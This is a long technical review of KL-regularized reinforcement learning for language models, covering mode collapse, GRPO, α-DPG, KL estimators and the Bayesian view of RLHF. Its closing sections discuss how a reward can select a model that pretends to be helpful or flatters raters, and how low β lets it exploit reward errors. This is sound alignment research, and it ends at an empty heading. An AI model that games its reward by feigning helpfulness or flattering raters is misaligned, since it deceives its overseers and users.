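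The main experiment used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues fine-tuned a theorem-proving model with seven billion parameters on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They compared α-DPG with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each reply relative to the average for several replies to the same prompt. The last column shows how varied the proofs were, measured by the entropy of the lemmas they used.

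| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

The α-DPG rows are the most informative because they share a target and an algorithm and differ only in the divergence. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increased pass@1 by nearly ten percentage points and lowered pass@256 by seven, so the direction of fit matters in practice, at least for this model and task.

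The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret. The main GRPO baseline has no KL penalty, so it has no tilted distribution as its target, a case the next section covers. The version with β = 0.1 came close to α-DPG at α = 0.25. Their pass@256 scores differ by 1.5 points, or three problems out of 200. A variant of GRPO that favours unlikely correct proofs scored 67.7% and 86.0%, about the same as α-DPG at α = 0.9.

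The results also don't show that misspecification is the cause. The original model solved 86.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, and the filtered distribution would solve all of those on the first attempt. No trained model had a pass@1 above 72.2%, so all of them were far from the target on these unseen problems. The divergence may have affected the course of training more than where it would have ended.

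Other divergences have shown similar benefits. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep referring back to the starting model during training, using a divergence that requires samples only from that model. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries, and less forgetting on other tasks. Dymetman cites these results as further evidence against the reverse KL.

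### A target that is already concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of variety to the target in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the conference version of the paper on the two-peaked simulations. They treat language models as flexible enough to fit a target well with either direction of the KL divergence. If that is right, a perfectly trained model that lacks variety must have been given a target that lacks it.

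Their argument rests on the odds between two outputs in the tilted distribution:

log(π*(x)/π*(y)) = log(π0(x)/π0(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the target makes the better reply exp(100) times as likely as the other, or more than 10^43 times. With finely graded rewards, the target is therefore already close to the single-reply limit described earlier.

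For any β, two replies with the same reward have the same odds relative to each other in the target as in the reference model. So if one correct answer is rarer than another with the same reward under the reference model, it remains rarer by the same factor in the target.

When two outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β can determine which is more likely. In the running example, answer B has a reference probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1, while answer C has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2. They are equally likely in the tilted distribution when β = 1/log 3, or about 0.91. C is more likely when β is smaller than this, and B is more likely when it is larger.

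*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every possible action keeps a nonzero probability. But in the example above, the worse reply's nonzero probability is below 10^−43.

Reversing the KL penalty is not a reliable cure either. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model, so changing its direction changes the target as well as the fit. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the optimal policy when the penalty is β × KL(π0, π):

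π(x) = β × π0(x) ÷ (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the three answers at β = 1, this gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, which favours C more than the tilted distribution's 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.1 it gives C only 0.94, while the tilted distribution gives it more than 0.999. The "mass-covering" penalty can therefore make the target either more or less varied. The results of Li et al. are open to the same doubt, because a different penalty towards the starting model would also have changed the target.

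### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target by changing the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for a good reply and an anchor z, the good reply that the reference model finds most likely. Every good reply x then gets the reward

r(z) + β × log(π0(z)/π0(x))

The added term cancels the reference model's preference among good replies, so they all become equally likely in the target. In the five-output example at β = 0.5, the three valid outputs have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The term changes their rewards from 1 each to 1.39, 1 and 1.10, which gives each a target probability of 0.30. The success rate is 91%, compared with 88% for the ordinary tilted distribution.

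Equal probabilities make sense for a few distinct answers, but less sense for free text. A correct proof padded with pointless steps would be as likely as a clean one, and padded proofs far outnumber clean ones. If texts can have any length, the rescaled rewards also have no upper limit, and infinitely many correct texts can't all be equally likely. In practice, MARA adjusts only the replies in each sampled batch, so training is unlikely to reach that extreme.

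The paper's first version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tests MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, a three-billion-parameter model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either answer if it was correctly formatted. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and still learned the format.

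This result is better evidence for MARA than for the explanation behind it. The two answers have equal rewards, so the target keeps the reference model's odds between them in every run. The paper reports that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which is more likely under the reference model, so some evidently settled on 2. Those runs can't have reached the target. The runs that settled on 1 reached it only if the reference model almost never outputs 2, so something in the training probably contributed to the collapse.

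In the second task, a chat model answered creative prompts and a reward model scored the answers. On a different reward model, not used in training, MARA averaged 1.45, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.17 for the untrained model. MARA produced 4.14 distinct kinds of answer and GRPO 3.96, a difference smaller than the standard error. MARA did better with the reversed penalty, with a score of 1.60 and 4.62 distinct kinds of answer. But every trained model scored below the untrained one on a measure of how much answers differed in meaning.

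The third task was to design drug molecules with a limited number of calls to a scoring function. On one of two benchmarks, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for a strong existing method. MARA's molecules were no more varied in their broad structure. MARA seems to help a search find more good candidates, which is useful even if they resemble one another.

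### What would settle the dispute

The two sides partly mean different things by diversity. For Kruszewski and colleagues, a model is diverse if it keeps every correct answer in its original proportions, so the filtered distribution is the ideal. For GX-Chen and colleagues, that distribution is not diverse enough if the original proportions are very uneven. A method could therefore succeed by one standard and fail by the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes mode collapse to maximizing expected reward itself.

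With pass-or-fail rewards, tilting raises the success rate on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the target's pass@k can't be lower than the reference model's for any k. When training lowers pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%, the cause must therefore be a poor fit to the target, the course of training, poor transfer to new problems, or the absence of a KL penalty, rather than the tilted distribution itself. The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues explains a different observation, that correct answers which were rare before training stay rare.

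Their argument is much stronger when rewards are finely graded and β is very small. The target then has almost no variety to preserve, so a more accurate fit under either direction of KL would make the model less varied. A forward-KL method would help only if the developer also chose a different target, as Kruszewski and colleagues do.

Researchers could check whether a trained model is less varied than its target. On a task with few possible answers, they could measure the reference probabilities, calculate the tilted distribution, and compare it with the model's output. If the two match, the loss of variety comes from the target. For longer texts, they could estimate the target by weighting samples from the reference model by exp(r/β), but at a small β a few samples would carry nearly all the weight and the estimate would be poor.

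If the trained model is less varied than its target, either the network can't represent the target or training fails to find it. If representation is the problem, a larger network should reduce the loss. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest another test, which is to start α low and raise it gradually during training. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path taken during training affects the result. If the two models end up equally narrow, the best policy the network can represent is probably narrow too. Dymetman's tiny model collapsed less when training began from a moderate β, which suggests that the path matters, but Kruszewski and colleagues left the test on a large model for future work.

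## Training without a KL penalty

The path of training matters most when the objective has no KL penalty. If rewards are pass-or-fail, all policies that always pass then get the same score under the objective. Which of them training produces depends on the starting model, the update rule and the stopping time.

### Recipes that drop, keep or move the penalty

The original GRPO includes a KL penalty relative to a fixed reference model, but several recent recipes remove it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how much to reason before it answers, and sets the penalty's coefficient β to zero throughout. The base model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so a penalty for diverging from it would hinder exploration of those behaviours.

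*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, gives a more practical reason for omitting the penalty. The policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two H100 processors. In *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on reasoning with tools, the printed objective includes a KL term, but the listed settings give that term a weight of 0.0, so the formula alone would suggest the wrong target.

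Other recipes keep a KL penalty but measure it from a model other than the starting one. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline for models trained from scratch has a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, relative to the policy that generated the latest samples. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end, and its errors increased during training. This kind of penalty limits each update but doesn't tie the policy to its starting point, so it doesn't make the target a posterior.

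Developers can also reset the reference model to the current policy at intervals. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. Resets also change the target, because the stages compound like the rounds of exponential weighting described earlier.

These examples show that some models are trained without a KL penalty, but not how common this is among the largest developers. *Aryabhata 2* used only two processors and *DeepTool* at most four. The penalty remains common in training on human feedback.

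### Stopping early as conditioning

Even without a penalty, one idealized form of training passes through the tilted distributions. Natural-gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, rather than by how much it changes the parameters. Consider a single decision in which the policy can give each answer any probability. In very small steps, the log-odds between two answers x and y change at the rate

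r(x) − r(y)

After training for time t, the log-odds have therefore changed by t × (r(x) − r(y)), and the policy is

π_t(x) = π0(x) × exp(t × r(x)) ÷ Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. It is also what repeated exponential weighting gives when each round is very small.

In the running example, answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A developer who stops training at t = 2 gets the optimum for β = 0.5 without computing a penalty. If training continues indefinitely, the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on the highest reward, as it does when β goes to zero.

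So the objective alone doesn't determine whether training amounts to conditioning. Every checkpoint along this path is a posterior, even though plain reward maximization doesn't have a posterior as its target.

### How ordinary policy gradients drift

Language models usually turn a set of scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. An ordinary policy gradient changes each answer's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, a(x), which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the resulting change in log-odds:

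rate of change of log(π(x)/π(y)) = π(x) × a(x) − π(y) × a(y)

Unlike in the natural gradient, each answer's probability multiplies its update. Suppose A is wrong, with a reward of 0, and B and C are both right, with a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.4, so B and C each have an advantage of 0.6. B's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and C's at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The log-odds of B against C therefore start to grow at a rate of 0.12, although the two answers are equally good. Conditioning on a right answer would leave the odds at 3 to 1.

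We can calculate this drift exactly. Because B and C have the same advantage, exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_C) stays constant during training, where z_B and z_C are their logits. The sum of the three logits also stays constant. Together, these two constants determine the odds at each success rate.

| Success rate | β of the tilted distribution with this success rate | B:C odds, natural gradient | B:C odds, ordinary gradient |
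|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | – | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 3 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 3 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.14 | 3 to 1 | 74 to 1 |

The first step of the ordinary gradient points in the same direction as supervised training on the filtered distribution, which gives 0.75 to B and 0.25 to C. If that target stayed fixed, the odds of B to C would drift for a while and then return to 3 to 1. But the policy gradient is computed from the current policy's successes. Once the odds reach 8 to 1, the new samples have the same odds, so training doesn't return them to 3 to 1.

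With a KL penalty relative to π0 and exact gradients, the odds still drift at first because the penalty's gradient is zero at the starting point. They return to 3 to 1 by the end because training can settle only where the adjusted rewards of all three answers are equal.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* concludes from its theorem that collapse is inevitable and that the odds diverge exponentially. That is too strong for this example, because the advantages shrink as the success rate approaches one, and the odds eventually grow only with the square root of training time. The paper's abstract also states a different law, the natural-gradient law, in which log-odds change in proportion to the difference in reward. This law predicts no drift between equally good answers.

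The paper adds that the initial values of π(x) × a(x) determine which answer wins. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, B and C both start at 0.15, so the odds between them don't change at first, even though C has twice the reward. Once the average reward passes 1, B's advantage becomes negative and C takes over. The initial values therefore affect how long training takes, but with exact gradients an answer with a uniquely high reward eventually wins.

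The experiments give some support to the practical concern. In one, a policy moved through a grid with several equally good regions placed symmetrically. GRPO put most of its probability on a single region, even with a bonus for randomness. The paper's alternative, rescaling the rewards, found all the regions. On a two-dimensional grid it reduced the distance from the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, but on a four-dimensional grid only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

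The desired distribution there was proportional to reward, which the alternative method is designed to produce and GRPO isn't. This distribution also differs from the result of conditioning, because with pass-or-fail rewards it would make B and C equally likely and erase the starting model's preference between them.

### Staying close to the starting model

Other evidence seems to suggest the opposite. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty tends to find one close to the starting model. They attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current outputs.

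Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained some models by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, and others by supervised fine-tuning on successful examples from outside sources, such as solutions written by a stronger language model. They then tested both groups on unrelated tasks. At similar performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models had kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised models had lost much more.

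To find out why, they built a small version of the problem with images of handwritten digits. The network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a 4, the correct answers were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They then measured how much the network forgot about a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. KL(π0, π), measured on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, KL(π0, π) accounted for 71% of the variation.

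Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would solve the digit task with the least KL divergence. These labels come from the pretrained network's filtered distribution, and supervised training on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training explicitly toward this conditioned distribution therefore worked better than relying on reinforcement learning to end near it.

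They also compared four training methods on the science questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers performed like GRPO, while one that learned from both correct and incorrect outside answers performed like supervised fine-tuning. So the source of the samples mattered more than whether training included failures. This supports their explanation, though only for one task and one model.

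Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem that goes further than their experiments. Under its conditions, policy gradients converge to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(π, π0). The proof assumes that every update fits the current policy's successes completely, or with errors that add up to a finite total. In the three-answer example, a complete fit gives B and C their conditioned probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 in one round. An ordinary gradient step moves only part of the way, and the odds then drift as in the table. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that neural networks don't generally meet the theorem's geometric conditions.

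The experiments are still compatible with the drift. Consider three policies for the same example, each with a 99% success rate:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL(π, π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Supervised training on C alone | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

Policy gradient training ends much closer to the starting model than supervised training on a rare answer does, so we expect it to forget less. But it also loses most of the correct answers in C. The KL divergence can be small despite this large loss of variety because the starting model gave the rare correct answers little probability.

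### Losing variety after every answer is right

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found that the variety of a model's outputs kept falling even after training had reached perfect accuracy. They treated planning as finding a path between two points in a network of 100 points, and trained a one-layer transformer on about a fifth of the possible pairs. Each valid path earned a reward of 1. They measured variety by sampling 100 paths for each pair and counting the distinct valid ones.

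Without a KL penalty, the model reached and maintained 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but eventually produced only one path for each pair. As its paths became less varied, its accuracy on new pairs also fell. Adding a penalty kept the paths varied but lowered training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

The drift formula can't explain the later part of this loss. Once every path is valid, all rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and so is the expected update. But the algorithm Wang and colleagues analyse doesn't subtract the average reward, so each batch still makes the sampled paths more likely. These changes cancel on average across runs but not within a single run.

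Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* by giving every reply a reward of 1, so that there is nothing to learn. They prove that under certain conditions the policy's entropy still falls on average. The result also holds if every reply has a reward of −1, which one might expect to spread the probability out. In their experiments, entropy fell in both cases, as predicted.

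A simplified case shows how noise accumulates. Suppose a model gives B 75% of the time and C 25% of the time, and in each round we refit it exactly to ten of its own replies. C's expected probability stays at 25%, but the chance that two independent replies differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from an initial 37.5% to about 13% after ten rounds. Eventually a batch will contain only one of the answers, and the model will no longer be able to produce the other.

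GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of replies, so it makes no update when every reply in a group passes. The late collapse in the planning study therefore needn't occur in GRPO. Huang and colleagues found that subtracting such a baseline slowed the loss of entropy, which fits the explanation. But while some replies still fail, GRPO can be affected by both sampling noise and the drift in expected updates.

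### Does training only reweight the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes its existing good answers more likely. The claim that training only reweights the base model's distribution is trivial if taken literally, because the base model gives every text some probability, so any other distribution over texts is a reweighting of it. The claim is informative if it means that the weights depend only on reward, as they do in the tilted distribution. Correct replies to the same prompt would then keep their relative odds. Ordinary policy gradients do not reweight by reward alone, even in the three-answer example.

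Much of the evidence comes from pass@k scores. Huang et al. cite Yue et al. (2025) and Tajwar et al. (2026), who report lower pass@k and less variety after training. In the theorem-proving experiments described earlier, GRPO without a KL penalty had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@256 than GRPO with one.

If pass@1 rises while pass@256 falls, the model must have become less likely to solve some hard problems. Suppose it solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time before training, then 90% and 0.1% of the time after. The average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. Exact conditioning can't produce this pattern, because it never lowers a success rate. But the pattern doesn't show whether training added any new abilities.

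The planning study provides evidence that training can do more than select among familiar answers. With the study's pass-or-fail rewards, each policy-gradient update is the same as supervised training on the current policy's valid paths. As the policy improves, it finds valid paths that weren't in the original data and learns from them. This raised accuracy on new pairs, while further supervised training on the original data lowered it. The formula for a single prompt doesn't describe how improvement on one prompt can change the odds on another. However, the model was tiny, and the task had a simple structure that it could learn.

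A fall in total entropy is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has lost variety. Huang and colleagues found that the entropy of wrong replies was usually several times higher than that of right ones. Total entropy therefore falls as the model makes fewer mistakes, even if the relative probabilities of the correct replies never change. Detecting a loss of variety requires measuring the correct replies separately.

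Huang and colleagues also propose a penalty for exactly this loss. Their conditional KL penalty compares only the correct replies of the current model with those of the reference model:

KL(π given success, π0 given success)

For each correct reply in a batch, the method computes how much more likely the reply is under the current model than under the reference model. It penalizes correct replies that have gained more than the average correct reply and favours those that have gained less. It doesn't penalize wrong replies, so their probability can fall freely.

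If the policy can take any form, the filtered distribution is the best solution at every positive penalty strength, because it always succeeds and has a conditional penalty of zero. With the ordinary KL penalty, the best policy approaches the filtered distribution only as β goes to zero. In the three-answer example, the best solution under the new objective has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 whether the penalty is weak or strong.

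Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. The model trained without a penalty was the most accurate on problems similar to its training set, but did very badly on the hardest competition problems. The conditional penalty gave higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty that preserved similar variety among correct replies. Some loss remained, because changing the network's response to one sequence also changes its response to others.

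### Penalties that don't enforce their stated target

A KL term in the code doesn't guarantee that training aims at the tilted distribution. Shah and colleagues show that common ways of estimating the penalty from samples push the policy in the wrong direction. For each sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. There are two widely used estimates:

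K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimators equal the divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. When the software differentiates the loss, it treats the samples as fixed. The resulting gradient leaves out how a change in the policy would change which tokens it samples, so it can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is accurate.

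| Estimate and placement | Average effect on training | Result in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct gradient of the penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Gradient of KL(π0, π) for each token | Stable |

Adding the k1 estimate of the KL penalty directly to the loss has no effect on average, because the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The result is in effect training without a penalty, with some extra noise in the gradient.

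Using K3 in the reward can push the policy further from the reference model. Suppose an answer's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference model to 0.05, so that ρ = 2. K1 is then −0.69, and subtracting β × K1 from the reward gives the answer a bonus, which helps its probability recover. K3 is +0.31, so subtracting β × K3 penalizes the answer and lowers its probability further. This feedback may contribute to the collapse, which Shah and colleagues tentatively attribute to high bias and variance.

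GRPO commonly puts K3 in the loss, which reverses the direction of the penalty for each token. For a reply of one token, the optimum is therefore the distribution given earlier for the reversed penalty, instead of the tilted one. In the example with one wrong answer and two right ones, a nominal β of 0.1 would give a success rate of about 94%, compared with more than 99.99% for the tilted distribution at the same β. The right answers keep their 3-to-1 odds in both cases, but β has a different meaning. Replies with many tokens depart further from the theory, because the gradient also ignores how earlier tokens affect later penalties.

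Shah and colleagues trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They compared the two stable versions, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, both models scored higher with K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient. The relative gains were about 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences for the seven-billion-parameter model, and about 16% and 4% for the other. Stronger penalties lowered performance with either version.

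They also tested asynchronous training, which saves time by learning from samples that an older version of the policy generated. None of the four versions gives the correct gradient in this setting, but with β = 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized training that was unstable without a penalty. A penalty can therefore be worth keeping for stability even when its gradient doesn't lead to the posterior.

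## Whether a system that samples from the posterior is a maximizer

Even when training reaches the tilted distribution exactly, people disagree about what kind of system it has produced. Training selects the distribution over answers that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty, and the system then draws each answer at random from that distribution. In the running example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the best policy gives answer A, which has the lowest reward, 28% of the time, whereas a reward maximizer would always give C.

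The draws aren't maximizing choices even when each answer's reward includes the penalty. At the optimum, all three answers have an adjusted reward of 0.77, so a system that picked the answer with the highest adjusted reward could give A every time. But only the mixture of answers is optimal, and always giving A would lower A's adjusted reward to −0.51.

### Is "reinforcement learning" only a redescription?

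Korbak and colleagues think the word "reinforcement" is misleading about why the method succeeds. They use an argument from neuropsychology called double dissociation, in which researchers infer that two abilities are separate because some patients lose only the first and others lose only the second. They argue that reinforcement learning without KL minimization makes a language model degenerate, while KL minimization without reinforcement learning works well, as in generative distributional control, which gets comparable results. They conclude that divergence minimization accounts for the success. In their view, calling the method reinforcement learning is "just a redescription" that is correct only for a special reward that includes the policy's own log-probabilities, and it gives no reason for choosing that reward.

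The first premise looks weaker now than it did in 2022. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture by Lambert, shows a seven-billion-parameter model trained for about a million episodes with β = 0 and a reward from an automatic check. The reward climbed while the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture describes as healthy. Such runs can still lose variety, but reward maximization doesn't always ruin a model before developers stop training it.

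The second premise is correct but too weak to support the conclusion. Generative distributional control doesn't maximize an expected reward, but it still needs a standard for good output to define its target. If we remove the reward from the KL-regularized objective, only −β × KL(π, π0) remains, and the best policy is the unchanged reference model. So the evidence shows that a developer can avoid maximizing expected reward but still needs the information in the reward.

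The label "divergence minimization" is also broad enough to cover ordinary pretraining, which involves no feedback. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long added entropy and KL terms to their objectives. Whether the result still counts as reinforcement learning is a matter of definition, and depends on whether the reward is allowed to change with the policy.

### Every policy is a posterior for some reward

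The complaint about redescription applies equally to the Bayesian label. Take any policy π that gives every answer a positive probability, and define the reward as

r(x) = β log(π(x)/π0(x))

Tilting the reference model by this reward gives

π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) = π0(x) × π(x)/π0(x) = π(x)

The policy is therefore an exact posterior, with Z = 1. Direct Preference Optimization uses the same inversion, but here it is applied to a policy that was not trained to maximize the reward. Suppose a software bug makes a model give answer A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. With β = 1 and a prior of 60%, 30% and 10%, the model is the exact posterior for rewards of about 0.49, −3.40 and −2.30. If a policy never gives some answer, that answer's reward must be minus infinity, which amounts to conditioning on the answer not being given.

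Any policy can be called a maximizer of something, because every distribution q is the unique maximizer of −KL(π, q) over π. The buggy model therefore maximizes an objective too.

Both labels become informative once someone fixes the reward independently of the policy. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the tilted distribution's log(π/π0) must rise by 1/β from A to B and again from B to C. Best-of-two sampling gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19. Its log-ratios rise by 0.92 and then by only 0.24, so it isn't the tilted distribution for these rewards at any β. With only two answers, there would be a single difference to match, and some positive β would fit any policy that had moved towards the better answer. Each further answer adds another difference that the same β must match.

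Nearly every fine-tuned model, including those whose fine-tuning failed, is a Bayesian update of its base model, so calling a model one is a claim worth testing only if it specifies the reward and the strength of the KL penalty.

### Whether to want a distribution at all

Korbak also published the argument as a blog post. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, agreed that separating the target from the training method is valuable. But he thought developers should often want a policy with no randomness, because the optimal action isn't random. In his view, the model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs.

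Suppose exactly one of three approaches will solve a problem, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With one attempt, choosing the most likely approach succeeds 50% of the time, while sampling an approach according to these probabilities succeeds 38% of the time. With two attempts, repeating the most likely approach still succeeds 50% of the time, while taking two independent samples succeeds 60% of the time. But a model that can use a record of its first attempt can do better by trying the most likely approach and then the second most likely, which succeeds 80% of the time without any randomness.

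Christiano proposed putting the need for variety into the reward, for instance by rewarding an answer for solving the problem given that earlier attempts failed. An answer is then worth less the more it resembles earlier ones. He regarded staying close to the original distribution as more of a hack. His own reasons for a KL penalty were to keep the model exploring and to slow its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

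Evan Hubinger disagreed because he doubted that people could ever give good feedback on demanding goals such as telling the truth. If the feedback is bad, staying close to existing data is an important protection against a model that exploits errors in the feedback. He added that staying close to the data isn't a hack if the model is meant to predict the world. The KL penalty then lets developers interpret the feedback as extracting a particular conditioned distribution from the predictor.

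Korbak similarly argued that web text already contains much human knowledge and many human values, so a reward model that only has to correct it can be less accurate than one that has to specify good behaviour from scratch. Asked about models that interact with an environment, he conceded that much depends on what the developer wants. Staying close to the original text may matter in itself for a conversational source of knowledge, but for a decision-maker it may be useful only as a means to an end.

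Christiano's argument assumes that the reward includes everything the developer cares about, while Hubinger's assumes that it leaves something out. If the reward is complete, preferring the tilted distribution to the best answer needs a separate justification, which the equivalence theorem doesn't provide.

Jacob Hilton expected any reasonable method of raising reward while limiting change to work, as long as training changes the model only a little. A well-tuned version of PPO could drop the explicit penalty, because the algorithm already limits each update. Korbak replied that such limits are implicit KL penalties, so one can still see the result as an updated prior. That is true, but by the argument above, one can see almost any change to a model that way. The previous section gave a stricter version of the claim, in which natural-gradient training stopped at the right time reaches the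 tilted distribution and ordinary gradient training usually doesn't.

The history of the KL penalty fits Hilton's view of it as a speed limit. According to the RLHF Book, the developers who first trained language models on human feedback set a target KL divergence instead of a fixed β. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per adjustment. Dymetman's proposal for pass-or-fail rewards is similar in that β follows from the chosen result.

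### Which condition the reward imposes

Hubinger's view became part of a larger research proposal, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), in which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider how to get useful work from a model that only predicts. For example, the model could predict what a capable and careful person would write. A prompt can condition the model directly, such as on the opening words of a document, and training on human feedback could condition it indirectly, such as on "some text that meets these criteria".

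Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a predictive model with a particular condition applied, rather than some sort of agent. If Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that it does, since the result describes a limit that real training may not reach.

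Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not identify which condition training has applied. A reward of 1 when a camera image contains a cat corresponds to a simple condition, but a reward for images that people find beautiful could lead the model to condition on a more beautiful world, on one rater's taste, or on an author who wants the rater's approval. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

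This is compatible with the formula for the tilted distribution. Once the reward, β and the reference model are fixed, the formula determines only the probabilities of texts, and the same text can have several explanations. Suppose the pretraining data come from three kinds of writers, and the reward is the log-probability that a rater approves of a text.

| Writer | Share before training | Chance of approval | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
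|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Flatterer | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Careless writer | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.39 | below 0.001 |

Lowering β eliminates the careless writer but never changes the 2-to-1 odds between the expert and the flatterer, because those odds come entirely from the reference model. If the flatterer were slightly better at pleasing raters, with a 95% chance of approval, it would become the likelier author once β fell below about 0.078. A small error in the reward therefore matters much more when β is low.

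Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the condition explicit by asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend bounding the reward above and below, which limits how much the update can change the odds between two answers. The limit also depends on β. With rewards between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply the odds by at most about 2.7 at β = 1 and at most about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

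They also see an advantage in models that predict actions from a requested reward, such as Decision Transformer. A developer can request a moderately high reward instead of the highest possible, as with a quantilizer. But the developer can also easily request a reward far beyond anything in the data, where the model's behaviour is hard to predict.

Hubinger and colleagues address Hilton's question of whether the explicit penalty matters by citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study by Gao and others, including Hilton. At a given KL divergence, a model trained with an explicit penalty got more of the reward it was trained on than a model whose training was stopped there, but no more of the reward that the study treated as true. Hubinger and colleagues infer that the form of regularization may not matter much as long as there is some. They add that the higher training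 reward means the penalized model did learn a different policy, and that the two policies might behave differently in other situations.

### When the reward is wrong

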